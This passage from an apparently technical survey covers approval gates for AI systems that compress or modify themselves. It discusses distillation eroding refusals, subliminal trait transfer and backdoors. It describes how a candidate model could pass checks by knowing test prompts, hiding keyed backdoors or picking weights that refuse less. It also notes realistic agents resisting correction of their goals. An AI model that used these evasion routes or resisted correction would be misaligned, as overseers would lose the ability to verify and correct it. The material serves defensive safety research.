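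The researchers varied the prompt template, the format that surrounds each message. One version was a chat template, which adds special markers to show where the user's message and the model's reply begin. The other was plain text. All students used the chat template in the tests, as they would in normal use. The table shows the share of harmful requests they complied with.

| Student and test | Before distillation | After, plain text | After, chat template |
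|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

The chat template did more damage in every row, although it also made the students better at following instructions. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template matters more than the teacher's, but their results for Gemma suggest that the combination matters most. Gemma complied with 51% of SORRY-Bench requests when teacher and student both used the chat template in training, but with only 17–18% when just one did.

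Further training on harmless tasks can weaken refusals even without a teacher. When Gemma trained on the dataset's own answers with the chat template, it complied with 53% of the SORRY-Bench requests. The table compares each student with its own earlier state, so it doesn't show how closely the students' refusals match their teachers'.

A gate that allowed distillation would have to specify the template as well as the prompts, just as it would have to fix the calibration data for quantization.

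### Preferences hidden in numbers

Students can also pick up traits that have no visible connection to the training data. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In their main experiment, a prompt told the teacher to love owls, and the teacher then wrote sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers also came to prefer owls. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) repeated the experiment with cats and Qwen2.5-7B. The student chose cats in 91.1% of its replies, compared with 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

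Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student started from the same model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like adding a fixed vector to the teacher's internal activations. The vector makes the teacher favor cats and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student trained on those numbers learns a similar vector, and with it the preference. A student that started from a different model represents cats differently, so training on the same numbers doesn't pass on the preference. When Blank and colleagues undid the student's change along this vector, more than half of the preference disappeared.

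A shared starting model is helpful but not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested thousands of pairs of small models with number sequences. They counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The last column gives the median increase in the probability of naming the animal among the students that exceeded all the controls.

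| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Inspecting the training data one example at a time may miss the signal. In the Pythia models, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched them only in how often each number appeared. The random numbers still passed on 40–92% of the preference.

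A self-modifying system that distills itself into a copy of its own base model creates the conditions in which this effect is strongest. The system could also write the training data under a prompt it chose, and so give the student a trait that the approved model doesn't have. The gate would have to control the teacher's prompt as well as the data.

### Unsafe habits from harmless examples

Habits that matter for safety can spread in the same way. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher agent to delete files and accounts. The teacher then wrote plans for safe tasks, such as producing reports. A filter removed every plan that mentioned deletion, and the students trained on the rest.

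When a task left the choice open, such as what to do about a suspicious file, the students chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. Part of the increase came from the format of the plans, from which the students learned to act at once instead of investigating. Even students whose teacher had learned reversible actions in the same format chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials. In a simulation that let the agents investigate first, the students irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of attempts, compared with 11.2% for the students of the reversible teacher and 6.4% for the untrained model.

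The three students, each from a separate training run, chose destruction first in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of trials, so one good student isn't enough for a gate to approve a distillation recipe. A second filter, which used a language model to look for any hint of destruction, removed one of 1,200 plans and didn't reduce the effect. Dang and colleagues suggest that filtering may even help pass on the habit, because it changes which tasks remain in the training data.

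Training a student model on correct answers to exam questions can change how likely it is to avoid harm. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more likely to accept harm when a business goal conflicted with human safety and one more likely to avoid it. Both teachers answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the students were trained only on correct answers. In tests with similar conflicts, Qwen2.5-7B avoided the harmful option in 58.7% of cases after training on the harm-avoiding teacher's answers and in 31.0% after training on the harm-accepting teacher's. For Granite-4.1-8B, which is from another company, the figures were 51.5% and 28.1%.

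Much of the signal was in the roughly 2% of tokens where the two teachers would have chosen differently, often ordinary words such as "how". Ignoring these tokens in training cut the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Having another model rewrite the answers didn't eliminate the gap, and neither did later training to prefer safer replies. Mistral teachers had a weaker and less consistent effect.

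Students of the two teachers showed no consistent difference in how often they refused harmful requests. A gate that tested only refusals could therefore approve a student that had become much more willing to accept harm when acting as an agent.

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a teacher's weakened refusal passes to its student. They had the teacher answer harmless prompts with its refusal direction suppressed by varying amounts, then trained students on the answers. At the strongest setting, the Qwen2.5-7B teacher complied with 92% of harmful requests and its student with 60%. Without suppression, the rates were 4% and 6%. The student's rate rose by 54 percentage points and the teacher's by 88, a ratio of 0.61.

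With Llama-2-7B, by contrast, a teacher that complied with 45% of requests produced a student that complied with only 5%. The student's rate rose sharply only once the teacher complied with more than 90%, and the student-to-teacher ratio never exceeded 0.32 at settings strong enough to measure it reliably. These ratios are rough because they are based on 100 test prompts.

### Habits that pass through logits but not through text

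A behavior that appears only in rare situations may be lost in sequence distillation. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger, such as a made-up word or a combination of common words. They trained the students on prompts that weren't designed to set off the refusals.

Sequence distillation passed on essentially none of the habit. Across all triggers, the students refused an average of 1.7% of triggered requests, slightly less than the 2.2% for models that had not been distilled. With logit distillation, the average was 20.5%. The highest rate was 85.5%, for Gemma-4B with a trigger made of the common words "name", "difference" and "many", while the student that learned from the same teacher's text refused 1.5%.

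A sampled reply shows a habit only if the habit appears in the teacher's output, which rarely happens without the trigger. The logits can show that a refusal has become slightly more likely even when the teacher doesn't refuse. That may be why the trigger made of common words transferred best, since parts of it often appear in ordinary prompts.

Broader changes passed through both channels. Teachers trained on science exam questions raised their students' scores on a related test by an average of 4.8 points with either method, even though the students' training data was unrelated to the test. The smaller gains are less certain. In one control, a student trained on number sequences scored 29.8%, while a student whose teacher had not seen the exam questions scored 28.3%, a difference of three questions out of 198. Most results also come from a single training run.

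The unwanted habit that Mansurov and colleagues studied appears only under certain conditions, and the same can be true of desirable refusals. A model may refuse only a few rare kinds of request, and harmless training text may contain no examples of those refusals. Sequence distillation could therefore lose the behavior that an approval depends on. Logit distillation is more likely to preserve that behavior, but also any backdoor.

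### Distillation as a way to build aligned systems

Some proposals for building advanced AI depend on distillation preserving a model's alignment, its tendency to do what its overseers want. The best known is Paul Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives them to copies of an AI assistant and combines the answers. This step is called amplification because the person and the copies together can answer harder questions than the assistant alone, though more slowly. A new model then learns to give the combined answers directly, and this distilled model becomes the assistant in the next round.

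The argument for safety is inductive. If the first assistant is aligned, and neither amplification nor distillation ever destroys alignment, every later assistant is aligned too. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested a version of the method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), but only on simple algorithmic problems, which can't show whether alignment survives.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that a student trained on a team's answers can give the right answers in training and still have learned something its trainers didn't intend. The next round then combines many copies of that student. Christiano replies that the student can be an inexact copy as long as it keeps trying to help and accepts correction, because it will then help its overseers find and fix its remaining flaws. The amplified team is also more capable than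 the student it trains, so it can search for failures and examine the student's internal workings.

The imprinting experiments support both sides. Tang and Yen's harm-avoiding teacher made its students more careful, so distillation can pass on good tendencies without explicit safety examples. But the harm-accepting teacher's answers were also correct, so overseers who checked only the answers would have accepted them. Christiano's reply therefore depends on the other checks being good enough. König and colleagues measured only one round of distillation, so their results don't show whether repeated rounds would amplify the inherited faults.

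### Could a distilled model pass the gate?

A smaller student will almost certainly not meet the strict grades of equivalence, because it computes a different function from its teacher. Proving that it stays within a useful ε is also infeasible, because the fastest verifiers need to match each neuron in one network with a neuron in the other. Training reduces the average difference between the models on the training texts but doesn't limit the difference on other prompts, and even small differences per token can add up over a long reply.

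A student could still pass a gate that only requires it to preserve named properties on a stated set of prompts, but it would need to be tested as thoroughly as any other new model. Harmless training data, correct answers and an unchanged refusal rate wouldn't justify a shorter test, because students in these experiments changed in important ways despite each of them.

A strict equivalence permission would allow distillation when the student only drafts tokens for speculative sampling. Apart from rounding, the draft model doesn't affect the distribution of replies, so even a student that had lost the original's refusals would do no harm in this role. The system would run faster but save no memory, because the original would have to stay loaded to check every draft.

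## Comparing two models by testing

Without a proof, a gate for quantized, pruned or distilled language models has to test them on a sample of prompts. The results can support a statistical guarantee about other prompts, but only if the test prompts resemble the ones the model will later receive and the candidate's maker did not know them in advance.

### What zero disagreements show

Suppose the original and the candidate receive different labels, such as refusal and compliance, on a share p of all prompts. A random prompt then gives matching labels with probability 1 − p, and n independent prompts all give matching labels with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If a test finds no flips, the largest p it can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that would produce this result only 5% of the time:

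(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug researchers use it to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has had.

If a test of n prompts finds no flips, the 95% upper bound on the flip rate is about 3/n. With 10,000 prompts, the rate could still be 0.03%, or 300,000 flips in a billion requests. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million prompts with no flips. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. If the test finds one flip, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n.

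The bound also depends on how accurate the labels are. If a judge model detects only half of the flips, the bound doubles to 6/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises readers of a drug trial that reports no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it.

Compressed models rarely produce zero flips. Even the 8-bit versions that Kaya used as a baseline flipped 3–10% of the labels. The rule of three therefore suits failures that should never happen, such as an agent deleting files without permission. When some variation is expected, a gate has to measure how much the behavior changed.

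### Showing that a shift is small

An ordinary significance test assumes that two models are equal and looks for evidence against that assumption. A small test often has too little data to detect a real difference, so a bad candidate can pass. Suppose the original complies with 5% of harmful requests and the candidate with 10%. A test that gives each model a separate set of 100 requests will miss this difference about three times in four.

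An equivalence test rejects the candidate by default. The gate's designers choose a margin in advance, such as 5 percentage points, and accept the candidate only if the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies entirely within it. A candidate whose true shift is 5 points or more then passes at most about 5% of the time. A small test gives a wide interval, so it leads to rejection.

Kaya set an equivalence margin of 5 points before testing whether 4-bit models continued harmful replies that had been started for them. With the judge model's labels, the 90% interval for the change ran from −3.0 to +3.0 points for Llama-3.2-3B and from −3.6 to +0.4 for Qwen3-4B, so both counted as equivalent to their originals. With the smaller set of human labels, the intervals ran from −9.1 to +10.7 and from −10.8 to +0.3. These labels showed no significant shift either, but the intervals extended past the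 margin, so they didn't give a reason to accept the models.

Giving both models the same prompts narrows the confidence interval. McNemar's test, the standard test for such pairs, uses only the flips, which are the prompts where one model complies and the other refuses. If the candidate is neither more nor less compliant overall, flips in the two directions should be equally common. When Kaya's 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B answered 400 jailbreak prompts, 54 flips went one way and 13 the other. The standard error of that shift is about 2.0 points. With different prompts for each model, it would have been 3.4 points, and reaching the same precision would have taken about three times as many prompts.

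Narrow margins still require many prompts. If 10% of the labels flip, a test needs at least 2,700 prompts to show that the shift is below 1 percentage point, and at least 270,000 to show that it is below 0.1. A shift of 1 percentage point still means 10,000 more compliant replies per million harmful requests.

The designers also need a reference comparison, which measures how much acceptable versions of the model differ. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) accepts both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of a model and flags another version only if it differs from both. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) pools results from all approved processors and settings. But a broad reference can hide real changes. When *DiFR* pooled runs of Qwen3-30B on two types of graphics processor, a slightly wrong sampling temperature became harder to detect.

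### Comparing whole distributions of replies

A gate that requires distributional equality can't rely on refusal labels alone. Gao and colleagues instead compare the text of the replies with a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. It counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token, and then computes

(average match within the original's replies) + (average match within the candidate's replies) − 2 × (average match between the two sets).

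If two replies from the same model match at 20 of 50 positions on average, and two replies from different models match at 18, the result is 20 + 20 − 2 × 18 = 4. The test rejects equality if the result is larger than two sets of replies from the original model would usually produce by chance.

With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test detected quantized and watermarked models at a median rate of 77.4%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit versions. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 produced a different distribution of replies from the weights Meta had published.

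Even with unlimited samples, this test can't detect every difference. Suppose one model answers "red red" or "blue blue" with equal probability, and another answers "red blue" or "blue red" with equal probability. In both models' answers, each color appears half the time at each position, so the result is zero even though the models never give the same answer.

The test also misses small changes in practice. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that it detected quantization in smaller models less than 20% of the time, well below the rates in the original study. For a larger model, detection fell to the false-alarm rate when only 20% of the replies came from the quantized version.

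Later methods use more information about each reply or choose more sensitive prompts:

- Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, take one reply to each of 100 ordinary user prompts and rank it among 100 replies from the original, according to how likely the original finds its tokens. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely.
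- Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" several times and compare the average log-probabilities of the first token.
- Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, search for prompts on which the top two tokens are almost tied. They prove that, as the sampling temperature approaches zero, tiny changes to the weights become easy to detect on such prompts and nearly impossible to detect on others.
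- Karvonen and colleagues give both models the same random seed. Over 98% of the sampled tokens then match if the model is unchanged, and the remaining mismatches are usually near-ties.

The table describes one test with each method. AUC is the probability that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Size of one test | Result |
|---|---|---|
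| Two-sample test (Gao and colleagues) | 25 prompts, 10 replies each | 77% of changes detected (median) |
| Ranks (Zhu and colleagues) | 100 prompts, 1 reply each | 39–64% detected at 4 bits, 5–13% at 8 bits* |
| Log-probabilities of the first token | 1 prompt, 10 replies | AUC 0.92, compared with 0.67 for the two-sample test |
| Near-tied prompts | 5 prompts, 3 replies each | AUC 0.90 |
| Shared seed (Karvonen and colleagues) | 300 tokens | AUC above 0.999 at 4 bits |
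| Internal activations (Karvonen and colleagues) | 2 tokens | AUC above 0.999 at 4 bits |

*Averaged over cases in which anywhere from none to all of the replies came from the quantized model.

Tests for approving a compressed model should show whether the change in its weights matters for safety. The most sensitive tests aren't the most useful for this. First-token log-probabilities, for example, can reveal a single step of further training, but quantization is already known to change the weights.

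Sensitive tests are more useful after approval, for checking that a server still runs the approved model. Near-tied prompts revealed lasting changes in eight of 53 commercial services within 23 days. In one case, the provider had replaced a 7-billion-parameter model with a different one twice the size, as its public changelog confirmed. An ordinary test repeated every day will eventually give a false alarm. *Sequential Conditional Paired-Sample Testing with Applications to Online Monitoring* (2026) presents a test for paired replies that stays valid however often someone checks the results.

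### Prompts the test never reaches

A statistical bound applies only to the distribution the test prompts came from. Suppose requests in a rare dialect make up one in 100,000 ordinary prompts, and the candidate never refuses in that dialect. A test with 10,000 ordinary prompts has a 90% chance of including none of these requests. The bound of 0.03% would be correct for ordinary traffic, but an attacker who discovered the fault could write every request in that dialect and never be refused.

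Sampling each kind of request separately helps with the categories that the designers can name. If 3,000 prompts in the rare dialect produce no flips, the rule of three limits the flip rate there to 0.1%. But nobody can list every condition that might change a model's behavior. It could be a particular phrase, a date or something that happened 50 steps earlier in a task. If the condition is a specific sequence of ten tokens, random sampling will practically never find it.

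Tests that check only the first token can also miss changes that appear later. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out that a provider could shorten replies without affecting the first token. An agent could likewise start a task exactly as the original does and act differently later.

### A system that knows the test

The rule of three assumes that the prompts are independent of the candidate. A system that knew the 10,000 test prompts could submit a candidate that matched the original on all of them and differed everywhere else, so zero flips would be no evidence that the two models agree on other prompts. Testing many candidates on the same prompts can have a similar effect, even without intent to deceive.

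A determined proposer can hide behavior even from tests whose prompts it does not know. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that anyone who can modify a classifier can give it a backdoor with a secret key. Whoever has the key can slightly alter any input so that the classifier gives whatever answer they choose. Without the key, no efficient algorithm that can query both the original and the modified classifier has more than a negligible chance of finding even one input on which they differ.

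The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most of modern cryptography does. A digital signature is easy to check but practically impossible to forge without the secret key, and finding an input on which the two classifiers differ would amount to forging one. "Efficient" means that the tester's running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The tester may choose each query after seeing the earlier answers, but may not look at the classifier's code or weights. Choosing between refusal and compliance is also a classification, so the argument should carry over to a language model if its maker can add arbitrary computations to it.

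A second theorem holds even when the tester can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It covers two simple learning methods that compute random features of the input and train a classifier on them. By tampering only with the random numbers used in training, a dishonest trainer can produce a classifier with hidden behavior that no efficient algorithm can tell from an honestly trained one. The proofs assume that two problems are hard to solve, one about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and the other about finding a hidden, fully connected group in a random network. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to other popular training methods.

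*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on such hiding. If the hidden condition enters a model only through the labels of its training examples, the training process must have learned the condition from those examples. A tester with access to the weights and equally many labeled examples can then learn it too. However, a gate usually has no examples of an unknown condition. The result also doesn't cover writing a condition directly into the weights, which a self-modifying system might be able to do.

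### Secret and adaptive tests

The gate can draw new prompts after the system submits its candidate. This restores the independence that the rule of three requires, so the bound holds even if the system knows how the test works and which distribution the prompts come from. The bound still applies only to the flip rate on that distribution.

The prompts should also look like ordinary requests. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could recognize benchmark questions and answer them with the genuine model. A candidate can't switch models if the gate controls its files, but it could still behave differently on prompts that look like a test. Zhu and colleagues use real user conversations for this reason, though they didn't test their method against an opponent who knew how it worked.

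An adaptive test uses early results to decide what to test next. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), a language model reads about 20 pairs of replies and describes a difference between the two models. A second step checks on new prompts whether the difference is real, correcting for the number of descriptions tested. This method can reveal changes that nobody thought to look for, but only if they appear in the sampled replies. Secret and adaptive tests help against accidental faults and simple evasion, but not against the signature-based hiding that Goldwasser and colleagues describe.

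### Looking inside the candidate

The first theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues applies only to hiding behavior from testers who can't see inside the model. A gate has both sets of weights, so it can check whether the candidate could have come from the transformation that the system claims to have used. For example, round-to-nearest quantization with a step of 0.05 never moves a weight by more than 0.025, and the gate can check this for every weight rather than a sample.

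The gate should require exactly the values that the stated method produces, not just values within a tolerance for each weight. If it accepted either of the two nearest grid points, a model with a billion weights would have up to 2<sup>1,000,000,000</sup> acceptable versions, and the system could pick one that refuses less.

Distillation can't be checked this way, because the student's weights need not resemble the teacher's. The gate could examine the student's training data, but the second theorem shows that for some learning methods, even the full data and weights aren't enough to rule out hidden behavior.

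### Letting a trusted party make the change

The safest way to get exactly the right values is for the gate's operator to make the candidate. The system only chooses a transformation and its settings, and the operator applies a fixed, deterministic tool to the original. Two operators can run the tool separately and compare the resulting files bit for bit. If the tool offers eight formats and four group sizes, there are only 32 possible candidates, and the gate can test them all. The system doesn't write the weights, so it can't hide a condition in them during the transformation.

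This works well for quantization and most pruning, which take little computation compared with training. For distillation, the operator would have to run the training with its own data, prompt template and random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that an untrusted trainer could instead prove that it ran the agreed procedure. The verifier would have to supply the random numbers or check how the trainer generated them, because their second construction tampers only with those numbers. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training.

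The operator also has to make sure that the server runs the approved files. Cryptographic proofs of this are too slow for normal use. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. A trusted execution environment is much faster. It is a protected area of a processor that can certify which code and weights it is running. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown for Llama 3 8B on one graphics processor. The server generated about 3% fewer tokens per second with 64 simultaneous requests and about 15% fewer with a single request. Users then have to trust the hardware maker instead of the company running the server.

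Even a transformation made in good faith can change which requests a model refuses, so the candidate still needs safety tests. The original could also be designed to misbehave only after quantization or compilation, and researchers have built such models. A trusted tool working correctly would then produce the harmful version. This risk is greatest if the AI system helped make the original.

A fixed tool also excludes any method that the system invents. A new kernel can still pass the gate if it comes with an equivalence proof. But a new compression method has no such proof, so people would have to examine the method and its code before adding it to the tool.

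## Approving a long series of self-modifications

An AI system that can rewrite its own kernels or compress its own weights may do so hundreds of times. An approval gate that is reliable for each change can still be unreliable over the whole series, because small errors and small differences in behavior add up. Suppose a gate has a 0.1% chance of accepting an unsafe change. If the system proposes 1,000 unsafe changes, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%.

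A gate that accepts only changes with a valid proof doesn't have this problem. Some theories of self-modification therefore require a proof for every change, but they differ in what the proof has to show.

### Proving that a rewrite is useful

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003. It runs one program that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and its utility function, which scores outcomes. The machine may rewrite any part of its code, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility.

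The machine must prove that rewriting itself now has higher expected utility than running its old code while it searches for a better rewrite. Suppose it gains one unit of utility per hour and has 1,000 hours left. A rewrite that takes 10 hours and doubles its speed would gain 990 × 2 = 1,980 units, so the machine must prove that it could expect less than that from continuing to search.

The axioms are the hard part because utility depends on the world, so the proof needs a formal model of it. If that model is wrong, the system can validly prove that a harmful rewrite raises utility. Nobody has a world model precise enough to prove that a new training run would make a language model more useful.

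### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal theory T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't predict everything the successor will do, so it would like to argue in general terms that all the successor's actions will be safe because the successor acts only when T proves the action safe.

This argument requires T to prove "if T proves that the action is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only when T already proves S. The agent would have to prove each of the successor's actions safe in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a successor. If T could prove "if T proves S, then S" for every statement S, it could do so for "0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would then prove that 0 = 1.

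Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in 2013. An agent can avoid it by giving its successor a weaker theory that its own theory can prove reliable, but each generation can then prove less than the one before. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed in 2014 that an agent can also fail by trusting its successors too easily. In their example, an agent must eventually press a button. Each version can prove that a later version will press it, so no version ever does. They discuss partial solutions to both problems, but no complete one.

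### Why equality asks for less

Under a strict equivalence permission, the gate only has to prove that the candidate and the original return the same output for every input. It doesn't need a model of the world, a utility function, or a proof that the candidate reasons correctly. If both models contain a theorem prover and act on its results, the equivalence proof shows that they act the same way, whether or not those results are true. The original's proven properties then carry over to the candidate, as with a verified compiler.

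People still have to trust the gate's proof checker, which can't prove its own reliability. But the checker stays outside the system and never changes, so no version has to prove that the next one reasons reliably. Each version behaves the same as the one before it, so the thousandth still behaves the same as the original, except for rounding errors, which can build up.

The tradeoff is that the gate rejects any change that would improve the model's answers. It will also reject some candidates that behave identically to the original, because no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs.

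A Gödel machine could also make behavior-preserving changes. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) points out that some self-modifications save computing time while leaving behavior essentially the same, but that it may be hard to write a utility function that allows only these changes. An equivalence permission puts the restriction in an external gate rather than in the utility function.

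### When agents keep their goals

Everitt and colleagues mainly study agents that have no gate at all. In their model, an agent chooses at every step both an action and the policy or utility function it will use next. What it does with this freedom depends on how it evaluates the future:

- A hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then. Its best move is to adopt a function that gives every situation the top score. A chess-playing agent of this kind would set its score to the maximum and stop caring about chess.
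- An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but doesn't foresee that a modification will change its later choices. It is indifferent between harmless and ruinous modifications, so it may damage itself by accident.
- A realistic agent uses its current utility function and does foresee the consequences. If it optimizes perfectly, every version it turns into will still act optimally by the original utility function.

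The last result needs no gate, but it assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. It also applies to bad goals, so a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its utility function.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop the assumption of perfect optimization. Their agent earns between 0 and 1 unit of utility per step and values each later step less by a factor γ. With γ = 0.9, the most it can earn in total is 10. At the start, its choices cost it at most η compared with the best possible plan. By step t, the expected loss from then on can be as large as

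η/γ<sup>t−1</sup>.

With η = 0.01, this reaches 0.1 after about 22 steps, 1 after 44 and the full 10 after 66. At the start, a loss 66 steps away is discounted to a thousandth of its size, so the agent loses almost nothing by choosing a successor that will eventually behave terribly.

Mistaken knowledge doesn't have this effect. If the agent optimizes perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01 per step, its expected loss never exceeds 0.2, however long it runs. It may misjudge a successor slightly, but it won't choose one that looks bad to it.

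These are worst cases, and the model leaves out operators who could step in. An external gate would be stricter than the agent if it applied the same standard to the sixty-sixth change as to the first.

### Would an AI want to improve itself?

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that a capable AI would have the same reasons to fear an improved version of itself as humans do to fear superhuman AI. Giving the successor the same training objective wouldn't remove the danger. An AI rewarded for making paper clips might have learned to value bending metal. A more capable successor might discover that casting clips is faster and learn to value casting instead. The successor would score better on the objective, but the two AIs would compete for metal.

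According to Salib, understanding this danger is easier than improving AI, and improving AI is easier than aligning a successor. AIs would therefore probably understand the danger before they could avoid it, and would choose not to improve themselves. Salib predicts a plateau at roughly human-level ability, at least if the choice is left to the AIs.

The argument is weakest for changes that keep the AI's goals intact. Salib calls running the same model on faster hardware "relatively limited and low-risk", though running much faster might lead to new priorities. A faster kernel is similar. An AI that worried about its goals changing would therefore have good reason to use an equivalence permission, even if it refused to be retrained.

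Another objection is that an AI might improve itself just because someone told it to, without weighing the risk to its goals. Salib sets aside tools that have no model of their own goals, but such tools could still drive a long series of improvements. Developers can also retrain a model regardless of what it prefers, and Salib acknowledges that competition pushes them to. Finally, an AI could improve in small steps and check each time that the next version still shares its goals, though this works only if the small differences don't add up.

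### How tolerances add up

Suppose a gate approves any change that moves an output by at most 0.01 from the previous version's value. After 50 changes, the output may differ from the original model's by 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. If the output is the probability of refusing some request, it could fall from 95% to 45% even though every change passed the gate.

Fifty independent shifts of 0.01 in random directions would partly cancel, typically adding up to about 0.07. But a system that always keeps the fastest candidate may shift the output in the same direction every time, and a system trying to remove its refusals certainly would.

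The remedy is to compare every candidate with the original instead of with its predecessor. The fiftieth version then also has to stay within 0.01 of the original, and no two versions can differ by more than 0.02. This has several costs:

- Earlier changes use up the tolerance. If the current version is already 0.009 away from the original, the next change can add only 0.001 in the same direction. The gate will then reject changes it would have accepted had they come first.
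- The operators have to keep the original in working order.
- Proofs become harder, because a candidate usually resembles its predecessor more than the original. The gate could instead add up the bounds it has proved for each step, but the sum overstates the difference when changes cancel.

People will also eventually want to replace the original, for example to fix a fault or add new knowledge. Drift is then measured from the new original, starting again at zero. Each new original therefore needs a full safety approval, or drift will build up again from one replacement to the next.

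Errors in testing add up as well. If each test passes a bad candidate 5% of the time, and a system submits 50 bad candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 92%, even with fresh prompts each time. Keeping that chance below 5% requires an error rate of about 0.1% per test. When a test finds no flips in n prompts, the stricter error rate raises the upper bound on the flip rate from about 3/n to 6.9/n, so the gate needs 2.3 times as many prompts per candidate to reach the same bound. If the series has no fixed end, the error rate allowed per test has to keep shrinking to hold the total risk below 5%.

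### Limited risk with unlimited improvement

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can keep the total risk limited and still go on accepting improvements forever. Let u<sub>n</sub> be the gate's chance of accepting the nth change if it is unsafe, and s<sub>n</sub> its chance of accepting the change if it is safe. Scrivens's "dual conditions" are

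u<sub>1</sub> + u<sub>2</sub> + u<sub>3</sub> + … is finite, and s<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub> + s<sub>3</sub> + … is infinite.

If u<sub>n</sub> = 0.01/n², the risks never add up to more than about 0.016, however long the series runs. If u<sub>n</sub> stays at 0.01, the sum grows without limit. The condition on s<sub>n</sub> rules out gates that are safe only because they eventually reject everything.

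Scrivens proves that many gates can't meet both conditions. The theorem covers classifiers, which measure some features of a change and accept it if the features fall in a chosen range. It assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap, so that any features found among safe changes also occur among unsafe ones. The proof has three steps:

1. For each possible set of features, let w be how common it is among safe changes divided by how common it is among unsafe ones. Then s<sub>n</sub> is the average of w over all unsafe changes, with rejected changes counting as zero.
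2. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on averages of products, gives s<sub>n</sub> ≤ C·u<sub>n</sub><sup>β</sup>. Here β is between 0 and 1, and C is a constant that depends on how large w tends to be.
3. If u<sub>n</sub> shrinks like 1/n² and β = 0.75, then s<sub>n</sub> is at most a constant times 1/n<sup>1.5</sup>. These numbers have a finite sum, so the expected number of accepted improvements is finite.

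The same argument works whenever u<sub>n</sub> shrinks like 1/n<sup>p</sup> with p above 1, provided that w is rarely very large. It doesn't cover slower schedules such as 1/(n·(ln n)²), even though they also have a finite sum. Scrivens notes that the theorem also may not apply to quantized weights or to systems whose allowed changes are restricted in advance.

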